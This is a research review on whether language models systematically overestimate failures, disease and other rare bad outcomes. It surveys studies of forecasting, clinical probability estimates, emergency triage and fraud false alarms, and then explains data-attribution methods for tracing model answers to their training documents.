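Accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. In an earlier paper by Nemkova and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 both labelled the coming month's trend and estimated the number of deaths. Its labels for Somalia were right 17% of the time, compared with 83% for labels derived from its own death estimates.

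Some models also make one-sided errors when they read reports of violence that has already happened. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had small open models classify events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Gemma 3 4B labelled up to 18% of battles between armed groups as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Much larger models may not make this error, but a forecaster that did would overestimate past violence against civilians.

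### Forecasts on other subjects

Forecasting tests on a broader range of questions show whether models overestimate the probability of events in general or only of bad outcomes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and found that all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

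| | Overprediction of "yes" | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8 points | 11.5 points | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.1 points | 7.9 points | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 points | 14.9 points | 0.182 |

Metaculus's human forecasters had a Brier score of 0.084. The three models made very similar errors, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the bias. Some questions had probably resolved before the models' training ended, which would make the models look better than they are.

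In a smaller set sorted by subject, overprediction was lowest for geopolitics (7.4 points) and highest for technology (24.9). The site's human forecasters had erred by almost the same amounts before ChatGPT's release (6.8 and 25.0 points). Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text, but the technology figures rest on only 24 questions, so the match could be chance. If writing about war were a major cause of overprediction, geopolitics would probably not have the lowest figure. But a "yes" on a geopolitics question can also mean a ceasefire or a treaty, which weakens this evidence.

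When "yes" is the good outcome, a habit of answering "yes" can't be mistaken for a tendency to predict failure. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four recent models forecast whether phase 3 cancer trials, the large tests late in a treatment's development, would be completed. About 75% were. The models' average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5, so every model overestimated failures by 4 to 10 points. This is some of the best evidence that current models predict too many failures in real outcomes, but it does not fit very well with expert writing about failures being the cause. Abandoned trials often never produce a paper, so a model that copied the medical literature should predict too many completions.

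A simpler explanation fits both results, which is that a model that pulls uncertain forecasts towards 50% will overpredict rare events and underpredict common ones. Most cancer trials finish, and most questions on forecasting sites seem to resolve "no". Asking about failures that usually happen, such as whether a new company will close within ten years, would distinguish the two explanations. A model biased towards predicting failure would overestimate the chance of closure, while one that pulls forecasts towards 50% would underestimate it.

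Models also differ in how readily they answer "yes", whatever the subject. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen, and corrected the accuracy scores for persistent biases in the answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested logical reasoning about probability and found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Such a difference could explain why Llama predicted so many more escalations than GPT-4o in Nemkova's study, but not why both models predicted more in Myanmar than in Poland.

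The models Wu and colleagues tested also predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. This test has its own problem of selection by outcome, because it included only advances that did happen. A sensible forecaster who thought some of them might take decades would also have guessed too late on average. The late guesses therefore may not mean that the models underpredict change.

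Many forecasting studies do not report the direction of the errors. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. On the more recent half, four Claude models, given no news, had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the overall rate of "yes". Only 34 of the recent questions concerned geopolitics, and on those Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. With so few questions, a few confident mistakes could produce that gap.

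Systems that can search the news now do much better. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The programs finished 1.25 points behind, within the margin of error, after trailing by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus prompts its own programs to put extra weight on things staying as they are. Good human forecasters do the same, but we can't tell from those programs' results how much change a model would predict without that instruction.

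Geopolitics may still be harder for AI than these overall scores suggest. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many expert forecasters think AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and finance, but struggles with geopolitical judgment.

### Forecasting a war as it began

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran in early 2026 let researchers test newer models on a conflict that began after the models were trained. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the news available at 11 points between 27 February and 6 March. The models answered 42 questions with probabilities.

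Before the first strikes, all five models rated war a serious possibility but still forecast a fairly quick diplomatic settlement, so their forecasts of the main outcome were, if anything, too optimistic. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave particular weight to reports of progress in the talks. No model predicted a world war at any point.

Some of their later forecasts erred in the opposite direction. Gemini gave Britain a much higher chance of joining the war than Claude or GPT-5.4 did, apparently because opposition politicians were calling for it. It also overestimated the chance that Iran would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After nine countries had become involved, all the models rated further expansion as likely, and their forecasts then were the least accurate of the study. Claude's were off by 65 percentage points on average. Across all the questions, the average error was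 28 points, and the models were most accurate on energy and trade.

These errors are a poor measure of calibration because the study averaged the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will be off by 42 percentage points on average, and one who says 100% by only 30. The score therefore favors exaggerated forecasts. Li, Li and Zhou partly acknowledge this when they warn that assertive models may look better than they are. They also treated an event as a non-event if it had not occurred by the time of writing, which could be little more than a week later.

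*Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites research by Thomas Chadefaux showing that bond markets also tended to underestimate the risk of war before it broke out. But when researchers look only at wars that happened, almost any earlier forecast seems too low. The Iran study has the same weakness because it covers a crisis that became a war. To find out whether models expect war too often, researchers would also have to study crises that looked just as dangerous at the time but did not lead to war.

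## Disease, accidents and fraud: model estimates against known rates

Medical researchers have much of the base-rate data that conflict forecasters lack. They often know how many patients with a given set of symptoms turned out to be healthy, and national surveys measure how common many diseases are. Researchers can therefore compare a model's estimates with known rates and, for a few open models, with the training text.

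### Disease counts in the training text

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) made both comparisons using The Pile. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for a gender, race or ethnic group. It then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of older models pretrained on The Pile alone. To rank the groups for each disease, it scored sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 of the diseases, official American survey data provided the real ranking.

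Chen and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near 0 at every model size. The models usually agreed somewhat better with the text, especially on gender, but they often disagreed with it about which racial group came first. Larger models followed the text less closely, as in the colour study by Liu and colleagues, but here they came no closer to the real figures. Newer models, including Llama 3, also did poorly, with a median tau of −0.05.

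The comparison with real prevalence may understate the models' accuracy. The official figures are rates per 10,000 people in each group, while the example sentence is about which group most patients belong to. Non-Hispanic White people make up about 58% of the American population and Native Americans 0.7%. If a disease were twice as common among Native Americans, there would still be more than 40 White patients for every Native American one. A model that ranked White first would then have correctly identified who the patients "usually" are, but its ranking would be marked wrong. The counts from The Pile have a similar problem, since writers have more occasion to mention members of larger groups.

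Cross-Care's greater limitation for the failure hypothesis is that it only ranks groups within a disease. A model could rank every group correctly for lupus and still greatly overestimate how many people have it. The study therefore doesn't show that models treat illness as more likely than health.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly loose connection between text and output. Hansen and colleagues searched RedPajama, an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, for mentions of 18 diseases near words for race. About 46% of the racial terms referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the American population. Hansen and colleagues suggest that writers often treat White patients as the default and don't mention their race. Some uses of "black" may also have had nothing to do with race.

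When GPT-4 wrote descriptions of typical patients, it exaggerated the racial skew in the RedPajama text for some diseases. It described an even larger share of patients with hypertension or lupus as Black than the text did. It over-represented Hispanic patients among those with tuberculosis, although the text under-represented them. Hansen and colleagues did not have GPT-4's training data, so some of the mismatch may come from sources missing from RedPajama.

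An audit of ClinicalBERT, a small 2019 model trained on notes from an American hospital, appears to show no connection between the model's probabilities and the word frequencies in such notes. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, took 98 sentences from such notes, changed the patient's race and gender, and measured how the probability of words such as "agitated" and "refused" changed. In 21 of 32 statistically significant comparisons, the model's probabilities and the word frequencies in the notes pointed in opposite directions. For example, "refused" was twice as common in the notes of Black patients as in those of White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a White man.

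The evidence is too weak to support Soetan's conclusion that the model generates most of its bias itself rather than inheriting it from the data. If the model and the notes were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 comparisons would point in opposite directions, and the 21 that did are within the range of chance. The paper's tables also list only 17 significant results. Every word frequency for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words, so one extra "agitated" would noticeably change the result. The frequencies are also word counts that ignore context, while the model's predictions depend on the whole sentence.

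Neither the audit nor Cross-Care rules out a strong influence of text on medical answers. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that ranks possible diagnoses by how often they appear alongside the patient's symptoms in two text datasets, Dolma and RedPajama. According to the paper's title, the program can match a language model. It was tested on diagnostic questions from a medical exam. The counts therefore contain useful information, but similar scores don't show that the language model reaches its answers the same way.

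How often a disease appears in training data can also affect a model's knowledge of it without changing the probability the model assigns to it. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that models interpreted medical jargon better when it appeared more often in pretraining data, where many abbreviations common in hospital notes were rare. Extensive writing about a rare disease might therefore help a model recognise it in the few patients who have it, without raising the probability the model assigns to it in everyone else.

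### How a wrong starting point changes a diagnosis

Doctors call the chance of disease before a test the pretest probability. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses breast cancer screening to show why it matters. Suppose 1% of the women who attend have cancer, and the mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and 99 of the 990 healthy women do too. A woman who tests positive therefore has about a 7% chance of having cancer.

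A model that estimated the pretest probability at 10% would count 100 of the 1,000 women as having cancer. With 80 true positives and 90 false ones, it would calculate a 47% chance of cancer after a positive result. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the 47% figure could lead a doctor to treat a probable false alarm as a likely cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) measured such errors in GPT-4. It reused a survey from *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), in which 553 American clinicians estimated the chance of disease in short cases. GPT-4 answered each case 100 times. The table shows median estimates beside the ranges that an expert panel drew from published evidence. Cardiac ischaemia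 is a lack of blood flow to the heart.

| Case | Evidence before test | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Evidence after positive test | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

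GPT-4 also estimated the probability of disease after a negative test, and all four estimates were too high. Of its 12 median estimates for these cases, 10 were above the range supported by the evidence and none was below it. This is the most direct sign in medicine that a model overestimates the probability of disease, though it comes from four cases and a model that is now very old.

The errors had different causes. For pneumonia, GPT-4's estimate before the X-ray was much too high. According to Morgan and colleagues, a positive chest X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6, which raises a patient's probability from 33% to 56%. GPT-4 started at 72% and would have reached 87% even if it had interpreted the X-ray correctly. It answered 95%, so it also overrated the X-ray.

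GPT-4's estimate of the chance of cardiac ischaemia was about right before testing, at 3%, but far too high after a positive exercise test, at 69%. A positive result multiplies the odds by at most about 2.7, which would raise a 3% chance to roughly 8%. Reaching 69% would take about a 72-fold increase in the odds. Too many heart patients in the training text would not explain that jump unless writers also favoured cases in which the test was right, for example by leaving out routine false positives. Rodman and colleagues did not test this, and they say the reason for the errors after positive results is unclear.

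The question about urinary infection suggested the wrong diagnosis. It described a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, which actually indicated harmless bacteria. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 apparently accepted the suggested diagnosis, so its error may be due more to the question's wording than to how it estimates the risk of infection in older men.

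GPT-4 could do the arithmetic when the question provided the numbers, but struggled to choose realistic ones when it did not. In a fifth case, a disease affected one person in 1,000, and a test detected everyone who had it but wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people. A positive result then means about a 2% chance of disease. GPT-4 nearly always got this right, while the clinicians' median answer was 95%.

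Clinicians also overestimated disease, usually by more than GPT-4 did. Doctors and models learn from many of the same textbooks and published cases, so the shared error fits the failure hypothesis. But clinicians also have other reasons to overestimate. They may fear missing a serious illness, and participants told Morgan and colleagues that they seldom thought in probabilities. A model could learn the error from the way doctors write about suspected disease, even if the literature described sick and healthy patients in the right proportions.

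### Estimates for real patients

Short written cases may themselves encourage high estimates, because patients who have a cough and a fever in exam questions or case reports seldom turn out to be healthy. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, instead used hospital records from 660 patients. Two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, estimated each patient's chance of having sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure.

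The models' stated percentages barely distinguished sick patients from healthy ones, scoring about 51 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Llama's estimates for heart failure were off by 77 percentage points on average. Since only 11% of the patients had heart failure, most of those estimates must have been far too high.

This apparent severe pessimism disappeared when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. The average gap for heart failure fell from 77 points to 1. A patient's sex can't justify such a change, so the original figure seems to have depended on the exact prompt. The prompt also described every patient as "getting worse", which could itself make a model's estimates more pessimistic.

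Gao and colleagues also read probabilities directly from the models' scores for "yes" and "no". These always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. Among the patients, 11% had heart failure, 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 43% had sepsis, so the estimates were much too high for the first two and too low for sepsis. Nearly constant answers produce this pattern without any pessimism, as do forecasts pulled towards 50%. A study restricted to rare diseases would have found only the overestimates.

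A much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, made errors in the opposite direction. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested it on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors can estimate the risk with the revised Geneva score, which adds points for findings such as a fast heart rate or recent surgery. The researchers generated all 384 possible combinations of findings and asked the model to rate the risk for each as low, intermediate or high, without naming the score.

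When Claude disagreed with the score, it usually rated the risk lower. Claude gave a low rating to 24% of the profiles that the score classed as high risk when the prompt listed every finding as present or absent. The share fell to 1.4% when the prompt listed only the findings that were present and added that the patient had none of the others. When asked separately how many points each finding should get, Claude gave the published values all 20 times, so it had not forgotten the score.

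Heston and Hwang think the long list of absent findings probably made the patients seem healthier. The score is an estimate and the profiles were not real patients, so a rating below it is not necessarily a mistake. But a model with a strong general tendency to expect disease should not underrate risk this often, especially for an illness that doctors write about because missing it can be fatal.

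### Triage and the cost of being wrong

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A model might recommend going to hospital because serious illness is likely or because a small chance of it is too dangerous to ignore.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the notes from 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. The models rated urgency on the same five-level scale the hospital's doctors had used. Each model, on average, rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did. The difference ranged from 0.15 of a level for GPT-5 Instant to 0.74 for Grok 4.0.

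The models also predicted which patients the doctors would admit to hospital. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek v3.1 wrongly predicted an admission three to five times as often as they missed one. GPT-5 Instant greatly underestimated admissions, identifying fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted, yet in the same answers it slightly exaggerated how urgent those patients' cases were. A general expectation of illness does not explain both errors.

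The doctors' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the doctors could see the patients, while the models had only age, symptoms and any recorded measurements. Vital signs were missing mainly for people who were clearly not very ill. Without reassuring readings, a model may have assigned these patients a more urgent level as a precaution.

Missing information had a similar effect on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on cases written by clinicians, with small changes to details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 65% of responses to cases that needed no medical care. The share was 95% when the case described only symptoms and 34% when it included examination or test results. For example, 13 of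 16 responses advised a young man with a sore throat to see a doctor within two days, but none did when the description included a negative throat test.

ChatGPT Health was cautious in some cases, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies. In most of these errors, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The test covered only two emergencies, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies.

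Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model favours the middle of the scale, perhaps because its training data contained too few extreme cases. This is almost the reverse of the failure hypothesis, which holds that dramatic cases are too common in the text. The researchers did not examine the training data, though, and part of the pattern comes from the scale itself, because the model can only overstate the urgency when someone needs no care and only understate it in an emergency.

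The perfect results on textbook emergencies suggest another way that writing about failures could mislead a model. If that writing mostly describes typical strokes and full-blown allergic reactions, a model may recognise those immediately but miss an emergency that develops gradually. Heavy coverage of disasters would then make it underestimate the danger in less dramatic cases.

Smaller studies don't settle the direction of the error either. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, ChatGPT rated 15% of cases as too urgent and 5% as not urgent enough. But *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese symptom descriptions, found that the model it tested repeatedly missed urgent cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 and two other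 models also underrated some breathing problems.

### Causes of death and memorable dangers

A well-known human comparison for accident estimates is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how often 41 causes of death occurred. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate quieter ones, such as diabetes and stroke.

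People who keep every guess near the middle will overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, however newspapers cover them. The stronger evidence that coverage affects estimates is that people gave different estimates for causes that were about equally common. A test of language models should check for the same difference.

Replications with language models are hard to find, although the task would be easy to give them. Researchers could ask about pairs of causes that kill similar numbers of people but appear at very different rates in an open corpus. If a model trained on that corpus consistently gave higher estimates for the cause mentioned more often, text frequency would be a likely reason. Questions about national totals might only test the model's memory of published statistics, so researchers should also describe individual deaths and ask for the probable cause.

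Even a clear result would show only that models confuse dramatic deaths with common ones. Every item on Lichtenstein's list is a death, so the task can't show whether models expect death over survival. For accidents, a better question would be how likely a particular journey is to end in a crash. If risk depended only on distance, the 2006 accident figures from Gordon and Van Durme imply roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of a crash on a 1,000-mile flight and about a 1 in 39,000 chance on a 10-mile car journey. The text mentioned each plane crash thousands of times as often as each car crash, so a model whose estimates followed the number of mentions would overestimate the danger of flying far more than the danger of driving.

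If a model put the risk of the flight at 1 in 1,000, its estimate would be about 80 times too high, but the error would barely affect the usual forecasting scores because it is less than a tenth of a percentage point. To detect it, researchers would have to look at the ratio of the estimated risk to the real one.

Psychologists often explain errors like those in Lichtenstein's study by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Several benchmarks test language models for such human biases, but their design makes them poorly suited to measuring the effects of training data.

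*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases with 30,000 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in a detail meant to trigger the bias. In one example, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on a campaign. The second version first asks whether the share should be above 87%. If the model then picks a higher share than in the first version, it shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen. The study found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models.

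The same model answers both prompts, so an expectation it learned in training affects both answers and largely cancels out of the difference between them. If a model put the risk of a plane crash at 5% without a trigger and at 6% after reading about a recent crash, the test would measure a bias of one percentage point but not the much larger error in the first answer.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Malberg's test for one group of biases and found that the triggers moved three models' average answers by 3 to 8 percentage points. Another group concerns information that stands out, and some of its prompts mention vivid or recent events. But the score for that group depends on whether a model changes its choice when two options swap places. The models did so in 30% to 66% of cases, which is a serious weakness in a model used as a judge but doesn't measure how models estimate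 the frequency of disasters.

Examples in a prompt also affect a model differently from how often something appears in its training data. A model can refer directly to every word of a prompt while it answers, but the effect ends with the conversation, whereas the effect of millions of training documents is spread through the whole model and persists in every conversation. How a model reacts to one vivid crash in a prompt therefore doesn't show whether it has learned accurate crash rates. Examples don't necessarily improve predictions, as *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports.

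### False alarms in fraud and software

Companies also want models to find rare problems in large collections of files, such as fraudulent invoices or exploitable software flaws. Because these problems are rare, most of a model's alarms can be false, which may make it seem to overestimate how common the problems are even when it doesn't.

Consider a detector that catches 90% of fraudulent invoices and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. The numbers are invented, and the table shows what would happen with 10,000 invoices:

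| Share of invoices that are fraudulent | Frauds caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Researchers often test such systems on balanced sets, in which half the examples contain a problem, because they then need fewer examples to measure how many problems the system catches. A system that does well on a balanced set can therefore raise hundreds of false alarms in an ordinary accounts department. Neither the test result nor the number of false alarms measures the model's estimate of the fraud rate before it processed the invoices.

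Balanced data can also create a bias. If a company trains a model further on a set in which half the invoices are fraudulent, the training rewards it for expecting fraud half the time. Suppose this model gives an invoice a 90% chance of being fraudulent, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real invoices are fraudulent, the odds should be 99 times lower, which brings the probability down to about 8%. The model would be greatly overestimating fraud because of the company's choice of examples, not because of anything fraud experts had written.

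An instruction to report anything suspicious can have the same visible effect, as with the aid agency's early famine warnings. If missing a fraud costs 19 times as much as checking an honest invoice, it makes sense to check every invoice with more than a 5% chance of fraud, even though many will be honest.

To isolate an expectation learned in pretraining, researchers would need to use a model without further training on balanced examples and ask it for probabilities in neutral words. Their test set would need a realistic share of problems so that they could compare the model's average estimate with the real rate. To test for genre conditioning, they could present the same invoices once as part of a fraud investigation and once as routine bookkeeping.

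Selection by outcome may skew models less on software than on fraud. Models learn from a great deal of ordinary code that programmers published because it was useful, whether or not anyone had found a flaw in it. Security experts, however, write mainly about code that failed. A request to continue a program resembles ordinary code, while a question about whether a function is vulnerable resembles security writing. The same model could therefore write code as if flaws were rare and review it as if they were common.

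It is also hard to establish how many alarms are false. Some "clean" programs in a test set contain flaws that nobody has found yet, and a model that finds one gets a worse score for it. A tester can often confirm a suspected software flaw by writing an input that triggers it. An auditor may need bank records or a confession to confirm fraud, so the error rates for fraud will probably remain less certain.

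## Tracing a model's answer to its training documents

Comparing a model's answers with known rates can show that the answers are wrong, but not which documents made them wrong. Researchers try to identify those documents through data attribution, which means picking an answer and estimating how its probability would change if certain documents had been rarer in the training data or missing from it.

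The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. Researchers delete one document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models' answers. Doing this for every passage in C4, a web dataset that is small by current standards, would require training about 365 million models. Random variation would also hide most of the effects, because two training runs on the same text never produce quite the same model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a model retrained on unchanged data with a different random seed correctly recalled only about 86% of the facts that the original model had recalled.

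### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate a document's effect from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, slightly simplified, the influence of a document *z* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

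- θ is the list of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *f* is the quantity to explain, such as the log probability of an answer.
- ∇*f*(θ) is the gradient of *f*, which lists how much *f* would change if each parameter rose slightly.
- *L*(*z*, θ) is the model's penalty for its predictions of document *z*, and ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is the gradient of that penalty.
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table showing how sharply the average penalty over all the training documents curves as the parameters change, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
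- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that two lists can be multiplied entry by entry and added up.

Researchers first compute ∇*f*, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the answer more likely. They multiply it by *H*⁻¹, which shrinks any movement that would greatly worsen the model's predictions of its other training text. They then compute each document's gradient and combine it with this result. The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty. Researchers do the first two steps once per answer and repeat only the last for each document, so the method takes far less computation than retraining.

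The score is a rate of change, so in a training set of *N* documents, adding a second copy of *z* changes *f* by about *I*(*z*)/*N*, and deleting *z* changes it by about the opposite amount. In an invented model with one parameter, where ∇*f* is 2, *H* is 4 and ∇*L* is −1, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−1), or 0.5. With 1,000 training documents, deleting *z* would lower the answer's log probability by about 0.0005.

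### Making it work on a large model

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are independent of the error signals at the output. Two small tables can then replace the layer's enormous one, and a computer can invert them quickly. A final correction measures how much the gradients actually vary in each direction.

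The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible penalty, but developers stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a modified Hessian that is always invertible, so the score now estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model to predict *z* better while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. The score could miss a document's effect early in training on how the model learned everything afterwards.

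*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a much simpler model, similar to logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of removing an example. It also compresses each gradient by random projection, which turns a list of millions of numbers into a much shorter one while roughly preserving how similar any two lists are.

Most early studies of large models scored only a sample of the training text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) scored all 365 million C4 passages for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, TrackStar, compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and scaled all the gradients to the same magnitude so that long passages would not dominate. The index took up 87 terabytes.

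Some newer methods, such as SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025), consider how a model changed during training as well as its final state. This should bring their estimates closer to the results of actual retraining, but the methods are hard to use on many questions at once. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards and away from its own answer, then measure which training texts it predicts better or worse. The texts can be grouped in any way, which would suit a comparison between scholarship and news. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of a model's internal machinery, rather than its answers, to training data and checks the results by changing that data.

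### Do the predictions match retraining?

Park and colleagues proposed a demanding test in which researchers train a few hundred models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up its documents' scores to predict how strongly the model will favour an answer, then compare the predicted ranking of the models with the real one. On small image and language models, TRAK did about as well as a method that requires training thousands of models, and ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast. Older influence methods did much worse.

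TRAK worked on a small benchmark but failed on a large one. Chang and colleagues used it to find sentences that state a given fact. With 300 distracting sentences per fact, it scored 0.401, where 1 means a correct sentence always comes first. With 19.6 million sentences to choose from, it scored 0.001, while TrackStar scored 0.365. They attribute most of TRAK's failure to details of how it computes and scales gradients, so the general approach may be sound. But a method that works on a small benchmark needs to be tested again at full size.

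In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find training documents that retraining had shown to matter. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They kept only the questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. The removed sentences clearly mattered for these questions, so a good method should rank them near the top.

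| What the removed sentences contained | Best share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that came from the removed set |
|---|---|
| Phrases such as "there are few" | 86% |
| Certain question structures | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Matching pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

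Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But for the Wikipedia facts, 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

Retraining also showed that a model can get some facts right without the sentences that state them. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts that Wikipedia covered well. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and retrained the model. The retrained model got only 261 of these facts wrong. It presumably worked out or guessed the rest from related text.

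*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. The size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in absolute terms or relative to the model's remaining error. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) compared predictions with the results of removing 1% of the data and retraining, for 48 different selections in each of four stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, the effects on the model's error shrank by a factor of 44, but the error shrank by a factor of about 600, so the effects grew from 0.08% of the error to about 1.1%.

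Making a kind of text rarer is easier to study than removing one document, because the effect is larger. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that small models trained with less of one kind of material learned the matching skill later. The delays in models of up to a billion parameters predicted those in 7-billion-parameter models quite accurately for six skills. But an expectation about how crises end may not behave like a skill, because a model can catch up on a skill with further training, while further training on the same skewed text doesn't correct the skew.

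### Finding the words is not finding the cause

Text matching is much simpler. Infini-gram, a search engine for training data, counts how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, highlights passages in an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and links to the documents that contain them. Both can search an entire corpus quickly.

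Finding a model's wording in its training documents does not show why the model gave the answer. If a model recommends "a proportionate response", a search might find thousands of documents containing the phrase, including some that argue for restraint. A model trained without those documents might make the same recommendation in different words. And a historical account that never uses the phrase could still have made the model more likely to recommend force.

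Chang and colleagues measured this difference using BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with a question. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding C4 passages that stated a fact (0.687 against 0.338). But training the model for one more step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer about 2.5 times as much, on average, as doing so on a passage chosen by BM25.

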